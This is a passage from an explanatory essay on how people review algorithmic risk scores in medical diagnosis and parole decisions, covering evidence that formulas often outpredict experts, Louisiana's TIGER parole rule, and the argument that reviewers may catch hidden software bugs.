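# Human review of algorithmic decisions in medical diagnosis and parole, and the argument from hidden bugs

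## How algorithms and people share decisions in diagnosis and parole

Doctors and parole boards use software that turns facts about a person into a risk score, a number or category giving the estimated chance of some outcome. For a patient the outcome may be a heart attack within ten years, and for a prisoner it is usually a new offence. Usually a reviewer then looks at the score and decides what to do. A reviewer is anyone who sees the algorithm's output on a case and can change the decision, such as a doctor, probation officer or parole board member. A decision to depart from the output is usually called an override.

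In many tests, these scores predict outcomes better, on average, than the professionals who receive them. Some critics of automation argue that a person should still review the scores, because the software may contain a fault nobody has noticed and someone should be able to catch the odd result. The strength of this argument depends partly on what the reviewer sees and can change, which varies widely from place to place.

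### A heart-risk score at the doctor's

Suppose a 58-year-old man in England goes to his family doctor for a check-up. The practice's software takes his age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure, cholesterol, family history and a few other details from his record and enters them into one of the QRISK heart-risk formulas. The formula gives each factor a weight, which researchers estimated from the records of very large numbers of earlier patients, and converts the weighted total into a percentage. His result is 12%, meaning that about 12 in 100 people like him will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years.

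The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes treatment guidance for the health service in England, recommends that doctors offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to patients who score 10% or more. The man scored 12%, so the guidance applies to him, but he gets a prescription only if the doctor offers it and he accepts. The doctor can correct a mistyped blood pressure and recalculate the score. She can also advise against the drug because of something the formula leaves out, or prescribe it to a patient who scores 8% and wants it.

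She can't easily check the arithmetic. She sees the inputs and the percentage but not the weights, and she can't tell by looking at a 58-year-old man whether his risk is 12% or 6%. A radiologist who uses software to help read a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) can more easily check the software's result. The software marks suspicious areas and scores the image, but the radiologist can read the same image without help, and then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

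### A parole score in Texas

Parole is supervised, conditional release from prison before the end of a sentence, and a person who breaches the conditions can be sent back. Probation is a sentence that a court lets someone serve in the community, usually instead of prison. Recidivism means a return to crime, but statisticians have to measure it using events they can count. Louisiana State University (LSU), whose researchers helped build the state's risk score, counts parolees who return to prison within five years.

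The Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026) sets out the state's scoring rules in enough detail to follow a case by hand. A parole officer working in the prison first adds up the prisoner's points, with more points meaning more risk. Up to ten points come from facts that won't change, such as his age when he first entered a juvenile or adult institution, earlier prison terms, past revocations of parole and work history. Up to nine more come from facts that can change: his current age, gang membership, completed courses, conduct and custody level.

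Suppose a man has five points, which puts him at "moderate" risk, the category for men with four to six points. The officer then looks up which of four seriousness classes the board assigns to his offence, and it is also moderate. A grid combines the two ratings into a score from 1, for the poorest prospects on parole, to 7, for the best, and his score is 5. The board's recommended approval rate for that score is 35% to 50%, and in the 2025 fiscal year its panels approved about 41% of the 14,954 people who had it.

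The panel makes the decision. Its members see the score along with information from victims, judges, prosecutors and police, and about the support the prisoner would have after release. Board rules give them "complete discretion" and describe the score as an aid. Votes clearly correlate with scores, but panels sometimes depart from them. They approved 12 of the 146 prisoners (8%) at level 1, the worst category, and 78% of those at level 7, the best. It is harder to tell how much the score itself influences votes, because panel members also look directly at many of the facts that went into it.

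Small errors in the inputs can change a person's level. If the officer had wrongly given the man two extra points, he would have moved from moderate to high risk and from level 5 to level 3, where panels approved 28% of cases. The scale also differs by sex. A woman with five points is low risk, and with the same offence she would be at level 6. A panel member who sees only a "3" on the file has no particular reason to suspect it should have been a 5.

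### How people measure a score's accuracy

People who call a score accurate are usually relying on one of four measures. The invented figures below illustrate all four. In this example, a formula has scored 1,000 people, and researchers have waited to see who had the outcome.

| Predicted chance | People | Had the outcome | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
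| 25% | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Suppose a doctor treats everyone who scores 10% or more. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who score at or above the threshold, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome who score below it, here 570 of 900, or 63%. If the doctor raises the threshold to 25%, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 83%. The formula hasn't changed, so a quoted sensitivity means little without its threshold.

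AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting half. The table's 100 people with the outcome and 900 without it form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The person with the outcome has the higher score in 48,900 of them, and 28,200 are ties, so the AUC is (48,900 + 14,100) ÷ 90,000 = 0.70. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

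Calibration is agreement between predicted chances and observed rates. The formula in the table is perfectly calibrated, so a quarter of the people given a 25% chance had the outcome. A score can have a good AUC and very poor calibration, because AUC depends only on the order in which people are ranked. If a programming error doubled every percentage in the table, the AUC would still be 0.70, but a doctor with a 10% treatment threshold would treat all 1,000 people.

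Even a perfectly calibrated score describes groups. As experts told the US investigative newsroom ProPublica, a score can correctly predict that 40 of 100 prisoners with a certain rating will reoffend without identifying which 40. Much of the unease about letting a score decide an individual case comes from this limit, and it would remain even if the software had no faults.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

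With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it, as with the family doctor and the Texas panel. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor, and the wearer gets alarms and can stop the pump. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone reviewing the case.

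Diagnostic algorithms usually advise a doctor, but regulators have authorised some that report a result without one. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then returns an instruction to see an eye specialist or to be tested again in a year, and no doctor reads the photographs first. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 patients and found a sensitivity of 87%, meaning that the system missed about one diseased patient in eight, and a specificity of 91%. The agency cleared two more systems for the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and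 AEYE-DS in 2022.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit won European approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classes as normal and leaves the others to a radiologist. The radiologist can therefore correct the error if ChestLink flags a healthy chest, but never sees the X-ray if ChestLink clears a diseased one. Each of these tools handles only a single eye disease or a single kind of X-ray, and a doctor still reviews any positive result before anyone treats the patient.

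### How much say parole boards keep

Most American parole boards treat a risk score as one piece of evidence among several. Wang (2025), who compiled the state statutes, found that most boards must consider fixed factors such as the nature of the crime or the results of a risk assessment, but they don't necessarily have to follow the score. In Virginia, a low score is among the ten most common reasons for granting parole, but the Virginia Parole Board granted parole to only 32 of the 2,609 people it considered in 2025. Wyoming, at the high end, grants parole to 76% of applicants, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective* (2025).

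Some states make it harder for a board to depart from a favourable score. Johnson (2025) reported in *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* that New York's board must explain its decision in writing when it refuses parole despite a favourable score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Hawaii goes further by requiring its board to grant parole after a "low" result unless the board has good cause or meets specific criteria for refusing, according to San Quentin News, a newspaper written by prisoners in California.

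Louisiana has moved the other way, and an unfavourable score now rules out parole. The state corrections department and researchers at LSU built its tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), about a decade ago with a federal grant of $1.75 million, to work out which prisoners most needed counselling, treatment or job training. The parole board began to consult it in 2018, and in 2024 the legislature made a low score a condition of release. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, a panel may grant parole only by a unanimous vote, and only to a prisoner with a "low-risk level designation" from a validated instrument. The statute describes this as a limit on granting parole, but in practice it applies earlier. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the risk threshold among the requirements a prisoner must meet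 before he can have a hearing.

Calvin Alexander, a Louisiana prisoner, had a parole hearing scheduled for September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. Two months before the hearing, ProPublica reported, officials told him by letter that he was no longer eligible because an algorithm called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. The rating is based mostly on a prisoner's past, including their crimes, age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole revocations, and it doesn't include anything they have done in prison to change. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings in early 2025, although some of them could not have sought parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its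 prison population.

Three years before the law, Alonzo Allen had gone before the board with the same rating and a similar record. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, his warden spoke up for him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole. His success can't show that the score was wrong, since many people with a moderate rating will stay out of trouble even if the rating is sound. But his case does show that Louisiana's board could once question a score and release someone despite it. Some members chose not to, and former members recalled colleagues who refused anyone with a moderate or high score well before the law required it.

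Louisiana now automates refusals fully but keeps a human decision for releases. If a fault makes a prisoner's score too low, a panel still examines him and can refuse parole, but if the fault makes his score too high, he never reaches the panel. Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended the rule as a way to stop hopeless petitions from crowding out deserving ones, though the number of cases before the board had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

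Parole releases in Louisiana have since fallen sharply, but the algorithm is only part of the reason. ProPublica found that in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the parole board held 714 hearings and paroled 185 people, compared with 1,785 hearings and 858 people in the two years before. At the earlier grant rate of 48%, those 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. The score rule excludes people before they get a hearing, so it can explain some of the drop in hearings, along with a new requirement of three years of clean conduct and a shrinking pool of non-violent prisoners. The unanimity rule and Landry's five new appointees to the seven-member board are more likely causes of the further drop from 343 releases to 185, which the score rule can't directly explain.

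The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, says in the annual report that about 23% of the people the board releases return to custody within five years, roughly half the rate for all released prisoners. That is weaker evidence for the system than it looks, because a board that picks the safest candidates would get a low figure even if its supervision did no good. Many prisoners whom TIGER keeps from a hearing still get out early under a separate law that cuts sentences for good behaviour. In 2025 the board began to review their files too, to set conditions for their release, which it cannot prevent.

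The rule was still in place after the 2026 legislative session. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 425 (HB 280)* (2026) describes minor changes to the parole rules for people who offended as juveniles that keep their low-risk requirement. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), an advocacy group's review of the session, lists several modest reforms, none affecting the score. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has argued that the rule may breach the US Constitution's ban on retroactively increasing a punishment, since prisoners had the prospect of parole when judges sentenced them. No court appears to have ruled on that. The number of people the rule can affect will shrink because the Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024) abolishes parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024. Prisoners with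 older convictions can still ask the governor to shorten their sentences, and the board expects more of them to do so.

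## Why critics want a human kept when the algorithm is more accurate on average

The argument for taking people out of these decisions is nearly a century old, and some of its earliest evidence concerns parole. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each parolee, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged who was likely to succeed. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

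### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them. Both methods can use the same facts, including ones that don't start out as numbers. For example, a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn can go into a formula as a 1 or a 0. Meehl found about 20 studies comparing the two methods, and the formulas did at least as well as the experts in all of them, although he had originally scored one as a win for the experts.

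Researchers ran many more such studies over the next 40 years. William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 of them in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), published in full in 2000. The studies covered predictions about diagnosis, response to treatment, parole violations and bankruptcy, among other things. Grove's team counted a study as favouring the formula or the experts only if the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. They found that 63 studies favoured the formula, 65 were about level and 8 favoured the experts. An earlier summary by Grove and Meehl gives these counts as 64, 64 and 8.

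In most of these studies the experts had all the information that went into the formula and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. Training and experience made little difference. The researchers had hoped to find the fields where people do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

Nearly half of the studies were ties, though, and Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because a formula is usually cheaper. That is reasonable if people want only a prediction from the expert, but most of the critics' reasons for keeping a person concern other things the person might provide.

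Formulas have an advantage partly because the same facts always produce the same score, whereas a tired doctor may weigh them differently on Friday than on Monday. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, add that experts often never learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to improve. They concede some exceptions, particularly in medicine. In a 1989 study, an intensive-care doctor made better predictions than APACHE-II, a score for critically ill patients. But the doctor had information the score lacked, from examining the patients and seeing their X-rays. Other researchers later found that the next version, APACHE-III, predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did.

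### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the researcher then learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken thigh bone. Psychologists call this the broken-leg case. A doctor may face a similar case when she knows that a patient has stopped taking a drug that is still on his record. A parole panel may face one when it has just heard that a prisoner is paralysed.

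Critics of formulas often use the broken-leg example to defend expert judgement in general. Grove and Meehl respond with a calculation. Suppose an expert and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 200 of them. They are equally accurate on the other 800, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the expert is more accurate overall only if right in more than 100 of the 200. The studies show that experts usually aren't more accurate overall, so in those cases their departures from the formula can't be right more often than wrong.

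That doesn't prove that every kind of departure is a mistake, as Grove and Meehl admit. Suppose the expert is right in 90 of the 200 disagreements and the formula in 110. Suppose also that 20 of the disagreements involve real broken legs, and the expert is right in 18 of them. The other 180 come from the expert weighing ordinary facts inconsistently, and the expert is right in only 72 of those. Compared with letting the expert decide all 200, a rule against all departures would gain 20 correct predictions, and a rule that still allowed the real broken legs would gain 36. Such a rule is hard to write, because experts who are weighing ordinary facts badly may also believe they have found a broken leg.

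The professor's case is easy because anyone can check that he is in a cast, and everyone knows that people in hip casts don't go to the cinema. Others can't easily check a parole board member's impression that a prisoner is insincere, and it isn't common knowledge how insincere prisoners will behave. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts should depart from a formula only for very clear reasons, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this advice.

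### Recent AI against doctors

The formulas in Meehl's studies mostly used a few facts that someone had already coded, but some newer systems can read the notes in a patient's file. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. They gave real hospital records to a preview version of OpenAI's o1, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*. The records came from 76 patients at a Boston emergency department, M3 Global Research reported. The model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

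With 76 patients, that gap is about nine people, and some of it could be luck. But the model also did better than physicians in the study's other experiments, one of which compared it with hundreds of physicians. OpenAI released this model in September 2024 and had much stronger ones by the time the study appeared.

The model's task was narrower than a doctor's job because it worked only from text, while an emergency room doctor can also look at the patient and listen to their breathing. The researchers stressed this limit in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reported Brodeur's point that a model could name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that might harm the patient, a harm that a score for diagnoses alone would miss.

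A year earlier, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft had reported a much wider gap in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Their system had to ask questions and order tests before diagnosing difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was right about 80% of the time, while a group of experienced doctors was right about 20% of the time. However, the researchers barred the doctors from using search engines or other outside help, and the journal chooses cases because they are unusual. The result is therefore better evidence of how the system handles hard cases than of how it would compare with a doctor on an ordinary day.

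### Parole boards against a formula

Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania predicted outcomes very poorly in a study from the late 1970s that Dawes and colleagues describe. The interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and danger to others, and the parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the people it released failed on parole within a year. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the outcomes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A formula using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the past year) reached 0.22, which still left about 95% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

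The most thorough recent comparison is *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022), which studied male prisoners in New York. Laqueur and Copus trained an algorithm on 4,168 men paroled between 2012 and 2015 to estimate each man's chance of arrest within three years. It used 91 facts about each man, including his age, sentence and arrest history. On men it had not trained on, its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for a violent felony arrest.

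Laqueur and Copus then used predicted risk to rank everyone who had come before the board, and modeled what would have happened if it had released the lowest-risk men first. The board had granted parole in just under 20% of cases. They estimated that it could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate, either overall or for violent felonies. The men it refused had about the same spread of predicted risk as the men it released.

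Nobody can know whether a man would have been arrested on parole if the board never paroled him, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The board may have refused some men because of alarming behaviour at the hearing that was missing from the algorithm's data, in which case the algorithm would underestimate the risk they posed.

Laqueur and Copus checked this in several ways. They followed 6,784 men whom the board had refused to release and who left prison when their sentences ended. The algorithm predicted their overall arrests accurately but slightly underestimated their violent ones. They also looked at 2017, when the board became more lenient and its release rate rose to 31%, so it probably freed some men it would have refused before. For that year, the algorithm predicted violent arrests accurately and slightly underestimated other arrests. Finally, they found that even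 if every refused man were twice as risky as predicted, the board could still have more than doubled its releases. These results are strong evidence that New York was holding many low-risk men.

The result is weaker evidence that the board predicted badly, because the board was also allowed to consider the seriousness of the original crime. A panel might accept that a murderer is now harmless and still think he should serve longer. The board also already had scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, so the study did not test people working without an algorithm. Laqueur and Copus say they are measuring the room for improvement, not proposing that their algorithm guide parole decisions.

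### What these comparisons leave open

A formula can look better than the average doctor without being better at telling sick people from healthy ones. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled but one is more cautious. The cautious doctor flags 90% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones as sick. The other flags 50% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. On average they flag 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A formula with the same skill that also flagged 30% of the healthy would catch about 78% of the sick, assuming scores in each group follow a bell curve. The formula does better than the average only because it uses one threshold for everyone.

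*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that differences between rules and doctors probably come from different thresholds, so the better method for a disease depends on how harmful a missed case and a false alarm are. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with differing thresholds by comparing an algorithm with each doctor separately, using data from pre-pregnancy health checks for couples in China. Some doctors rated almost everyone as high risk and others almost no one. The algorithm was clearly better than 46% of the doctors. The rest weren't necessarily better than the algorithm, since many had too few cases for a firm verdict, but an average would have hidden the differences between doctors.

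The comparisons also cover only the software and data that the researchers used. A hospital may install a later version or connect the software to different records. Most hospitals and parole boards are also deciding whether to have a person check the algorithm, and a test of a doctor against an algorithm can't show whether that check would improve the results.

### The critics' reasons

One reason to keep a person is that someone who meets the patient or prisoner can learn a fact that nobody thought to put in the data, as in the broken leg example. The best reply is that designers can add a fact once they know it matters, and then test whether it improves predictions. But no formula can include every rare fact, and rare facts of one kind or another turn up quite often. A narrower reply is to let reviewers depart from the score only when they can name a fact that someone else can check.

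Critics also want someone to be responsible for the decision. When Louisiana officials told Calvin Alexander that a score had cancelled his parole hearing, he couldn't hold the score to account, and the officials could say that the law gave them no choice. If a named person had made the decision, Alexander would at least have had someone to blame. But a reviewer who can't see how the software works may be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent. It may be fairer to blame the legislators who wrote the rule or the company that sold the software.

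Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several jobs that lawmakers might want a person to do, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity and being accountable. They think lawmakers often add a person without deciding which job that person should do. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists make it seem that adding a person to a machine gives you the strengths of both. In practice the combination has problems of its own, and a person who is there to take responsibility may be badly placed to correct errors.

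People also have a claim to be heard and to know why they lost. The law professor Danielle Citron made this case in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which was mostly about American welfare agencies. In US law, due process generally entitles people to notice and some chance to object before the government takes away something important. Citron argued that automated systems were undermining both, because people often couldn't find out which rule the computer had applied to them. The best reply is that people can get better reasons from a formula than from a person. A Texas prisoner could in principle see every point on his score sheet and dispute the wrong ones, whereas a panel member may not know what swayed her vote. The hearing can also be an appeal, which requires a person only in contested cases.

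Mercy has little to do with prediction. A board may want to release a dying man whose risk is moderate, or a woman who has plainly changed and whose score depends on crimes she committed at 19. An accurate score doesn't settle whether either deserves mercy. But discretion can also make a board harsher, and it may favour some groups. In Laqueur and Copus's New York data, white men were 37% of the prisoners granted parole and 32% of those denied, while Black men were 43% of those granted parole and 48% of those denied. That gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, but Laqueur and Copus estimated that the board could have eliminated racial disparities in release rates while still doubling releases. A state that wants mercy could let its board depart from the score only in the prisoner's favour.

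Loss of skill is a slower danger. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), predict that once software is demonstrably better at some kind of diagnosis, American malpractice law will in effect require hospitals to use it, because a doctor who overrules the software and is wrong will be easy to sue. Hospitals will then need fewer specialists, so fewer people will train, and eventually there may be too few experts to produce the data for the next generation of software.

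Critics also worry about what they call a "diagnostic monoculture", in which everyone in a specialty relies on the same kind of machine diagnosis. Suppose the software always mistakes one disease for another, and doctors follow it and give the wrong treatment. The hospital's records then show only that treatment for these patients, so developers who train the next version on those records have no examples of the right treatment working. The patients do a little worse than they should, and nobody has a comparison that would reveal it.

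Froomkin and colleagues would change malpractice law so that proper care requires meaningful participation by a doctor, and they accept that this will be expensive. The best reply is that a doctor who approves the software's output all day may not stay skilled. A hospital could instead pay some doctors to diagnose a share of its patients without seeing the output, which would preserve their skill and produce independent data. Froomkin and colleagues themselves consider a tax on machine diagnosis to support a corps of expert radiologists.

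The critics' remaining reason is that the software may be faulty. Every accuracy figure above depends on the program in use computing what its designers intended. If it doesn't, a doctor or parole officer who looks at each result may be the only person who could notice. The obvious reply is to test the software properly, which would cost less than paying people to watch it indefinitely.

### Which reasons would survive a perfect algorithm

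The arguments from responsibility, a hearing and mercy would still apply if an algorithm had no faults and always made the best possible prediction from its inputs, because none of them depends on the algorithm being wrong. A prisoner could accept that his 40% risk estimate was correct and still want to tell someone why he should be released.

The broken-leg objection would still apply too, unless the algorithm had every relevant fact, because even the best prediction from a set of inputs can be wrong when a relevant fact isn't among them. Loss of skill would matter less, since experts wouldn't be needed to correct the algorithm, but a hospital would still want people who could cope with a power cut or a new disease.

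Hidden bugs would no longer be a reason to keep a human if the algorithm were known to have none. A better system or a better way of finding faults weakens this argument, but neither affects the case for having a person there for the sake of mercy. People often give several of these reasons at once, and a good answer to one may not address the others.

### The hidden-bug argument

A hidden bug is a fault in code, parameters, data mapping or configuration that makes a deployed system compute something other than what was intended, without its operators noticing. If the heart-risk software from the family doctor's practice read "ex-smoker" as "never smoked", that would be a hidden bug. A model error, by contrast, is a wrong prediction from a system that is working as designed, as when mammogram software misses a tumour because it looks unlike the ones in its training data. A mistyped blood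 pressure is neither, because the software correctly processes a wrong number.

The hidden-bug argument for keeping a reviewer has five premises:

1. Deployed systems contain faults nobody has noticed.
2. Good average accuracy in tests does not rule them out.
3. A reviewer will notice some of the wrong outputs they cause.
4. The reviewer's corrections do more good than the reviewer's own mistakes do harm.
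5. No cheaper check does as well.

Someone can accept all five and still believe that the algorithm is much more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 patients, 100 of them because of a hidden bug, and a doctor working alone would be wrong about 2,000. If the doctor reviews the algorithm's outputs, corrects 40 of the errors caused by the bug and changes nothing else, the total falls to 960. Her review improves the results even though she would make twice as many errors as the algorithm if she worked alone. But if she also changes 50 correct outputs to wrong ones, the total rises to 1,010, which is worse than using the algorithm without review.

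Meehl's evidence therefore makes the fourth premise harder to defend, though it doesn't refute the argument. Experts who depart from a formula have usually been wrong more often than right, and they probably felt confident at the time. A reviewer looking for bugs needs something closer to the hip cast, such as a plainly absurd result.

Critics have mostly made the argument in pieces, but Citron came close to making all of it in 2008. Her main example was the computer system Colorado used to decide public benefits claims, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. She also warned that officials tend to trust computers too much. She wanted agencies to test their software, and she wanted hearing officers, who usually review a case after someone appeals, to explain in detail why they had relied on a computer's decision. She didn't assume that having a person glance at every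 case would be enough.

Froomkin and colleagues make a version of the argument about medical software that gradually goes wrong. They argue that hospitals may need a large body of medical researchers "to help audit and monitor the machines to spot anomalies". Their main worry is bad training data, which can produce model errors even in a system with no bugs. Their version also creates a difficulty for the third premise, because they think an outside observer might be unable to tell that the software's results were poor, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time would usually have even less evidence.

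The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a related argument about wrong inputs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries is entirely correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 130 times, or about 27%. Because the company keeps the formula secret, a judge or prisoner can't easily tell whether a mistake changed the score. A reviewer would have to notice such a mistake as they would a hidden bug, by seeing that the score doesn't fit the person. Rudin's remedy is a formula simple enough for people to check by hand, which would make the reviewer's job easier and might make some of it unnecessary. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, is more sceptical of reviewers and wants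 institutions to take over much of the oversight that governments now assign to individuals.

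## What a hidden bug is and why accuracy tests miss it

The hidden-bug argument begins by claiming that deployed systems contain faults nobody has noticed, and that good average accuracy in tests doesn't rule them out. Whether these claims are true depends partly on what counts as a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary used by engineers who work on systems that must not fail, such as aircraft controls. A fault is the cause of the trouble, such as a wrong line in a program. An error is the wrong value that results inside the machine, and a failure is a wrong result that reaches the user.

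A fault can lie dormant until somebody enters the input that triggers it. If a family doctor's heart-risk software treats "ex-smoker" as "never smoked", nothing goes wrong until an ex-smoker comes in. The software then underestimates the patient's risk and shows no warning. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure. Hidden bugs mostly cause such failures, because a crash or an error message would prompt someone to look for the fault.

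### Bugs and other causes of wrong scores

A score can also be wrong for reasons other than a bug. The invented examples below all concern a heart-risk formula.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bug | The software treats "ex-smoker" as "never smoked" | Correct the program |
| Model error | The formula gives 3% to a man with a rare inherited heart condition that isn't among its inputs | Add the missing fact, or accept the limit |
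| Biased training data | Doctors missed many heart attacks in women, so the formula understates women's risk | Find better records |
| Drift (a change in the population after training) | Heart attacks have become rarer since researchers collected the records, so the formula overstates risk | Re-estimate the weights |
| Wrong input | A nurse types a blood pressure of 210 instead of 120 | Correct the entry |

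Errors caused by biased data or drift are model errors, because the program is still doing what its designers intended. Researchers can look for them by running the formula on good, recent records and comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. But a bug may exist only in the copy that doctors use, and researchers could then test the published formula for years without finding it.

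Some cases are harder to classify. A mistyped blood pressure is a wrong input, but Avižienis and colleagues point out that a mistake from outside usually does harm only if the system has a weakness that lets it through. If the designers meant the software to reject a blood pressure of 1,200 and it doesn't, that is a bug. If they never thought about impossible values, the program matches its written specification, but Avižienis and colleagues count the specification itself as faulty because they judge a system by its purpose as well as by what its designers wrote down. A programmer's typing mistake, such as entering the wrong weight for smoking, is easier to classify because the program will be wrong about every smoker until somebody corrects it.

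A variable can also mean one thing in training and another in use. Suppose the researchers counted people as ex-smokers only after a year without cigarettes, but the doctor's software counts anyone who has stopped. This is a hidden bug, a fault in data mapping, even if the programmer followed the design document exactly, because the weight for ex-smokers makes sense only with the definition the researchers used to estimate it. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch justice inspectorate likewise listed a mismatch over who counts as a prisoner among the software defects in OxRec, a reoffending score that Dutch probation services use.

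Applying a model to a population it wasn't built for is usually not a bug. Dutch probation officers also use STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 for men suspected or convicted of sex offences. North American researchers developed these tools, and nobody has validated them on Dutch offenders. The inspectorate found no defects in the software but said it was unclear whether the tools worked well in the Netherlands. If they don't, the wrong scores are model errors, and the remedy is a Dutch validation study. A reviewer might also catch some of those errors, but that would be a reason to keep reviewers even if the software had no bugs.

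People will still disagree about some cases, because they have to work out what the designers intended, sometimes long afterwards. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise a failure only from its consequences.

### Whether deployed systems contain unnoticed faults

Nobody can give an example of a fault that nobody has noticed, so the evidence for the first premise is indirect and comes mainly from faults that people found late. Microprocessor makers, for instance, typically keep finding design faults for as long as a chip is in use, and publish lists of them.

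*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. If 10,000 clinics ran such a system continuously, each of these faults would cause an error about twice a year across all the clinics. A clinic that saw the error would probably see it only once, and might blame a typing mistake.

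Software is also harder to trust than a physical structure because correct results for some inputs don't guarantee correct results for the inputs between them. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 39-tonne one, but a program that is right for patients aged 64 and 66 can be wrong for those aged 65 if a programmer wrote "over 65" where the formula required "65 and over".

A developer's good record is only weak evidence that the next product will be as good. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has met some standard in all n of its past uses. Someone who knows nothing else about the method should put the chance that it meets the standard next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes in eight uses, that chance is 9/10, which they think is probably optimistic because a new product is never quite like the old ones.

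The first premise is therefore very likely true of hospital software that draws on dozens of databases. It is less certain for any particular small program, and a points score with a dozen questions could well be free of faults. But small programs can also have faults. OxRec uses only 13 facts about a person and had defects from its introduction in 2018.

### How a bug can last for years

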